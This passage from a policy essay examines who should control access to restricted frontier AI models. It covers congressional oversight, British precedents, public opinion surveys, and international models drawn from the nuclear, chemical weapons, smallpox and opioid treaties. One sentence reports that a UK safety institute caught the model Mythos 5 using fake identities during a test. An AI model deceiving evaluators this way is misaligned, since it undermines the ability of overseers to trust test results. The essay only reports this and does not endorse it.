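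A requirement for approval can also keep a rule in place when it needs to change. A Senate bill from 2025 would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Secretary of Energy could have proposed a different definition, but it would have taken effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. If Congress did nothing, the threshold would have stayed the same even as training methods improved.

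### How Britain does it

Under public health law, British ministers can issue emergency regulations that take effect at once but lapse after 28 sitting days unless both houses of Parliament approve them. An access authority could use the same procedure for restrictions on AI models.

In Britain, parliamentary votes on ministers' regulations have been a weak check in practice. The government normally commands a majority in the House of Commons, which last rejected such a regulation in 1979. During the pandemic, members debated some lockdown rules after ministers had amended them again. A renewal vote is probably a stronger check in the United States, where the president's opponents can control either house and will soon control both.

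Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose nine members come from both houses, shows another way a government can weaken its overseers. The prime minister nominates the members and can delay or cut their reports. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but he held it until after the December election, and the public saw it only the following July. Johnson then tried to have an ally chair the committee. Its members elected Julian Lewis instead, and the governing party expelled him from its parliamentary group. An American committee that chose its own leaders and published its own unclassified findings would be less exposed to this kind of pressure.

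### Whom the public trusts

Surveys show little public confidence in elected representatives. In June 2025, Gallup asked about 1,400 American adults how much confidence they had in various institutions. Only 10% had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" in Congress, the lowest figure of any institution on the list. The figure was 24% for large technology companies and 30% for the presidency.

Surveys about AI produce a different ranking, partly because they offer different answer choices. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, asked 3,128 adults who should test AI systems for safety. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies. That June, Pew Research Center asked roughly 5,000 Americans whether they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, and 44% did while 47% did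 not. Republicans were much more trusting than Democrats, which suggests that many people were judging the administration then in office.

All these surveys predate Mythos Preview, and none included a question about who should decide which organisations get a restricted model. They show clearer support for having independent experts test models than for having any particular body make that decision. People can distrust the present Congress and still want the power to replace its members, which they don't have over a developer's executives.

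### Slow, inexpert, leaky and partisan

Congress legislates slowly, as critics say, but oversight can move faster than legislation. Even a bill with support from both parties can wait for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing their leaders for a vote on theirs. The House members sent their letter 12 days before the controls on Fable 5 ended, but they had no way to compel an answer in time. A statutory duty to send the relevant committees the evidence within three days would have helped them more than faster lawmaking.

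Lack of expertise is a more serious problem, and Congress is partly responsible for it. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions for more than 20 years. Some members do know the subject, including Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Ted Lieu, who has a degree in computer science. In a letter they signed in June, they asked whether weaker public models had the same capability, which was probably the most important technical question in the dispute. An authority can't rely on such members holding the relevant seats, so Congress would need permanent staff who can test claims themselves.

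The worry that legislators will leak secrets dates back to at least the 1950s, when an internal CIA note, *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, opposed creating a similar committee for intelligence. It pointed out that members of the atomic committee, including the chairman, had just told the press about the hydrogen bomb, and asked whether an intelligence committee would one day announce that the agency had a spy in Moscow. The CIA had its own reasons to avoid supervision, but the risk is real. Small committees and security clearances for staff reduce it. Decisions about AI access also involve fewer lasting secrets than espionage does, because users eventually patch the software flaws at issue.

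A majority in Congress can abuse its powers as easily as a president. In 2018 Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee voted to release a classified memo attacking the FBI's investigation of Trump's campaign, over the FBI's objection that it left out important facts. A majority overseeing AI could publish a rival's confidential test results, or lift a restriction for a company that had paid for its campaigns. Congress should therefore vote on whether a restriction continues and on the rules for admission, but never on individual applicants. The minority should be able to see the same files and publish its own unclassified view.

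### When oversight becomes a formality

A committee can keep meeting regularly long after it has lost its influence. Officials who no longer fear it brief members after decisions have taken effect, miss deadlines for replies and still get the budget they asked for. Renewals pass without anyone asking for evidence. If members defend the authority to their colleagues more often than they question it, as members of the atomic committee did in its early years, outsiders should suspect that the committee is serving the authority instead of overseeing it.

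Comparing an authority's plans before and after a committee reviews them is a better test of oversight than public disagreement, because members can attack an official on television and then vote for everything she wants. By that test, the US Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had real influence, since it constantly changed the Atomic Energy Commission's plans, though it rarely made them more cautious.

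## Sharing authority between countries

Congress oversees the US government on behalf of American voters, but the June order on Fable 5 cut off hospitals and banks worldwide. Neither these customers nor their governments had a vote on it or a right of appeal. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the United States and China "producer states" and nearly all other countries "dependent states", because the first two control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the strongest models. Foreign customers who bought access through a cloud company lost the models at the same time as everyone else, because the order bound Anthropic itself.

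### What allies asked for and what they got

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the order. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset". President Macron said it was good that US officials recognised the danger of such models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He pleaded with the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and promised more money for French AI in case it did.

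The European Commission accepted that serious risks could justify restrictions, but argued that these should not discriminate against trusted partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, made a stronger argument when she pointed out that American and European financial systems are interconnected (quoted in The National, 2026). If attackers break into a European bank that couldn't repair its software in time, American banks may suffer too.

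Some delegates discussed a compromise with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, under which a few "trusted partners" would be exempt from the ban. A diplomat quoted in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) said the partners could be countries or companies. If Germany were a partner, its government could decide which German hospitals needed a model most, whereas Washington would make that choice if the partners were companies. Macron expected progress within weeks, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026).

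Foreign organisations got access more slowly than American ones. When the export controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the foreign partners in Project Glasswing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. ENISA had Mythos 5 for only about two months before Moonshot published a comparable open-weight model in November.

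Britain then lost some of its early access to new models. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September without first giving it to AISI, which it had never done before. The company said that only US organisations had the model so far and that it was working with the US government to add others, but it did not explain why it had left AISI out. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that AISI had caught Mythos 5 using fake identities in a test, but there is no evidence that this was the reason. A general American ban on sharing new models with Britain also seems unlikely, because AISI tested OpenAI's Astra the same week. FedScoop (2026) reported that on 9 September Anthropic's head of public-sector business told a conference that she wanted the Five Eyes, an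 intelligence partnership that includes Britain, to have all the company's tools.

Neither agency appears to have had a legal right to these models, and the EU's AI Office can demand access only for evaluation.

### What dependent states can do

Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access, but not to rely on them. A state can run open-weight or licensed models on computers it controls for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. It can keep its own copies of the weights in case a download site closes, share facilities with its neighbours, and train people to test and adapt models. It can also fix basic security faults, which still account for most successful intrusions.

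Almost no country can build a leading model. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars, and the EU hopes to build four or five centres of about that size. One American site, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000 chips. The EU would also import its chips, so the United States could still restrict their supply.

The history of satellite navigation suggests that allies may not rely on a promise of access. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, but it could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such assurances are never fully credible. An assurance is still more credible when breaking it would do more harm to the country that gave it. An agreement could require 30 days' notice before a cut-off, except in an emergency, and keep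 hospitals and power grids connected while officials from both governments examine the evidence in private. Allies also have bargaining power, because American AI depends on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines.

### The plan of 1946

The United States once offered to share control of nuclear technology, when it was the only country with the bomb. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, published a plan drafted by advisers under David Lilienthal. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main author. The advisers doubted that inspections alone could work. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions.

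They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could do only safer work themselves, such as running small research reactors. Any national enrichment plant would then break the rules whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only need to find it. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

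Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first, and it refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

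Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have rejected any offer. But the Baruch Plan would have let the Americans keep their bombs during the transition to international control, and it would have opened Soviet industry to inspectors under an organisation in which most members usually voted with Washington. The clause removing the veto over penalties made agreement harder and added little, because punishing a great power would probably have meant war with or without a veto.

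### Unequal and equal treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons. The other parties promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections, in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the five to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Most members gained more from their neighbours' restraint than they lost by their own, and several that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection.

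But the inequality of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done lasting damage. The five nuclear powers it recognises still have their weapons. India refused to join and later called the system "nuclear apartheid". In 1974 it tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming a group to tighten their sales, which made technology harder to buy even for treaty members that had kept their promises. In 2008 the same group made an exception for India, giving a non-member much of what members had received for forgoing nuclear weapons.

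An AI treaty could offer a similar exchange, in which dependent states agreed not to train models above some threshold in return for guaranteed access to other countries' models. They would be taking a greater risk than the buyers of reactors did, because a developer can end hosted access within a day, while a reactor keeps running for a while after its supplier stops cooperating.

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every member. Countries with chemical weapons had to destroy them, and no member has a veto on the 41-seat executive council. Members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. The convention now has 193 members.

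Equal rules were easier to accept because chemical weapons had become fairly unimportant to the strongest armed forces. Enforcing the rules was harder than agreeing on them. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 for using the weapons, but heavier penalties were up to the Security Council, where Russia had protected Syria with the kind of veto Baruch had wanted to rule out.

Every leading state regards its best AI models as important, so a ban on having them would be hard to agree on. A narrower rule that applies equally to every state is more plausible. For instance, every state could forbid the release of model weights that would help an amateur start an epidemic, since no government gains much from such releases.

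### Smallpox and the limits of custody

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only two acknowledged collections remained, one in the United States and one in Russia. A WHO committee reviews proposals for research on the live virus, and WHO teams inspect both laboratories.

Control of the smallpox virus is the closest precedent for shared decisions about use, because the United States and Russia, which hold the last stocks, let an international committee judge what their scientists may do with it. The arrangement has lasted partly because so few people need access. But the WHO cannot take the virus away from them. Its member states have set several dates for destroying the stocks and postponed them. The United States and Russia have argued for keeping the virus, while many poorer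 countries have argued for destroying it.

In 2018 a Canadian team under the virologist David Evans published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox that had apparently died out in nature. The researchers ordered pieces of DNA by mail for about $100,000 and assembled them into a live virus. Smallpox's genetic sequence has been public since the 1990s, so someone with enough skill could try the same with smallpox without getting a sample from either of the two laboratories that officially hold the virus. The WHO bars other laboratories from holding more than a fifth of the smallpox genome, but it depends on governments to enforce this and on companies that sell DNA to check their orders.

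Guarding model weights has the same limit. Moonshot produced a model with similar hacking ability five months after Mythos 5, without a copy of it. Two countries that secured their best weights under a joint committee would slow theft. To stop others from rebuilding the capability, they would also have to monitor the supply of AI chips, much as biologists now want to monitor orders for DNA.

### Opioids and the poorest countries

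A 1961 treaty controls trade in morphine and similar drugs. Each government estimates how much its patients will need in the coming year, an international board of 13 experts reviews the estimate, and imports may not exceed it. The treaty calls these drugs indispensable for relieving pain and tells governments to make sure they have enough.

In practice, rich countries get nearly all medical opioids. In 2017 a commission set up by *The Lancet*, a medical journal, found that low-income countries received about 0.1 of the roughly 300 tonnes of opioids, measured as morphine, distributed for medical use each year. It estimated that closing the global gap in pain relief would cost $145 million a year if every country could buy at the lowest prices. The treaty is only partly responsible. Many governments passed laws stricter than it requires, doctors feared prosecution, and few doctors had any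 training in using the drugs. Health ministries that buy little one year also tend to request little the next, so their estimates stay low.

An AI authority that demands proof of need could have the same effect. Suppose one country's health ministry has three security engineers for 40 public hospitals, while a network of eleven hospitals in a rich country has 30. If each engineer gets one account, the network gets ten times as much access for about a quarter as many hospitals. Ranking applicants by the number of people an attack could affect, a factor Anthropic gave great weight to in June, is no fairer to small countries. Estonia has 1.3 million people, so its power grid would rank below a single large American bank.

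The better response is a duty to supply as well as a duty to restrict. Uganda eased its morphine shortage by letting trained nurses prescribe the drug and providing it as a cheap liquid. Similarly, the AI developer's staff could scan the 40 hospitals' software and help local engineers install the patches. The authority could also publish how many organisations in each country had applied, received access and used it. A lack of applications from a country would then be treated as a problem rather than as a sign that the country had no need.

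### Where governments stand

The United States wants other countries to use American AI but does not want to share control of it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration set out to make American AI "the gold standard" and have allies build on it. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The June order worked against the effort to spread American AI. The Stimson Center warns that countries afraid of losing access may turn to Chinese models, and CEPA, a think tank in Washington, says European and Asian customers have begun looking for less erratic suppliers.

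China took advantage of the moment, and its top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation while the G7 was meeting (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). China had first proposed such a body in 2025, with Shanghai as its likely home. China gives up little by making the offer, which would suit many countries that can't get American models. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China also has export controls and could withhold its developers' next models.

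The EU presents itself as a trusted partner while trying to depend less on others. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the published law behind the EU's AI Office with the classified American threshold.

The UN has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to hold its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Neither has binding authority. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. An opinion article in UN Today describes a comprehensive treaty as unrealistic and expresses hope instead for a coalition of major powers with common thresholds and shared incident reports.

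The two producer states, the United States and China, may mean different things by "AI safety". Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks, says that Chinese officials and companies understand the term mainly as existing practical matters, such as American chip restrictions and rules on content. Tech Policy Press nevertheless presents a planned dialogue between the two governments as a way out of their contest.

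### Four proposals for AI

Most proposals for sharing authority over AI follow one of four patterns. Several leave details open, and in those cases the table uses the details of the arrangement each proposal is modeled on.

| Proposal | Who votes | Who inspects | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency like the IAEA | Member states, with board seats for the most advanced | International inspectors | States that accept inspection, if the treaty promises it |
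| A jointly run project | Participating states, perhaps by share of funding | Inspectors who look for secret projects elsewhere | Users approved by the participants |
| Certification of countries | Member states, which set the standard | An international body checks regulators, which check companies | Users in certified countries |
| Restriction by leading states | The leading states | Their own agencies | Countries and companies they trust |

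OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most advanced AI would eventually need something like the IAEA. Such an agency would do well on authorisation, since states would join by treaty and each would have some say. Verification would be harder than it is for the IAEA, which inspects the recognised nuclear powers only lightly. An AI agency would have to concentrate on the United States and China, the two countries best able to refuse inspection.

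A joint project would revive the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed that a single multinational organisation do all the most advanced AI development, with a ban on it everywhere else. Inspectors would then only need to find large secret training runs, without judging their purpose. States would have to agree on how to divide the votes. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, allocated votes by investment. The American member began with about 61%, and its share fell as others joined and invested more. A similar rule could make a joint AI project acceptable to Washington, but poorer countries would have almost no voice, and China would be unlikely to join as a junior partner. Truman's government also owned the atomic plants it offered to share, whereas private companies own the strongest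 AI models.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation set minimum standards for AI and certify countries whose regulators enforce them. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI developed in uncertified countries. Civil aviation has a comparable system, in which a UN agency audits national regulators and some governments restrict airlines from countries with poor supervision. Inspectors would see less than they would under an IAEA-style agency, and would probably miss a project that a state wanted to hide. But certification could start with a few willing countries, and others would have a reason to join if they wanted to sell to them. If certified countries also received access to restricted models, "trusted partner" status would have published requirements that a government could work to meet, and the government could defend its status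 before a review panel.

Leading states can restrict access without other countries' agreement. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that sorted countries into three tiers, with the best terms for 18 close allies, but the Trump administration withdrew them in May. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the Evian summit the heads of both companies called for a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but that no binding result followed. During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their limits on sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM, where decisions required every member's agreement. A similar committee for AI would at least give allies a vote on restrictions.

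Such an alliance would give no authority to the countries it excluded, and it would depend on keeping a lead in AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that states will get round any single point of control, and Graylin and Rosenwasser also doubt that export controls can stop the most advanced AI from spreading. Open-weight models are about half a year behind the most advanced models in hacking, so the alliance could gain time for security repairs but could not shut rivals out for long.

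That makes certification the best of the four for access decisions, probably with the United States and its allies as the first members. Testing agencies in certified countries could receive a restricted model on the same day as CAISI, and each government could nominate its own hospitals and power companies under common rules. The main obstacle is the US government, which would have to accept limits on a power it has only recently realized it has. Von der Leyen's point about connected banks gives it some reason to accept them, as does the prospect of losing customers to China.

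China would not be among the first members, and the arrangement could work without it for a while. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests a separate deal in which the United States would offer China tightly controlled access to Mythos in exchange for restraint. It would be hard to win support for that deal in Washington and to verify China's restraint. As a smaller step, both countries could report serious flaws in widely used software to its maintainers. Chinese hospitals already benefit when an American company patches a program they use, and American hospitals would benefit from fixes for flaws that Chinese models find.
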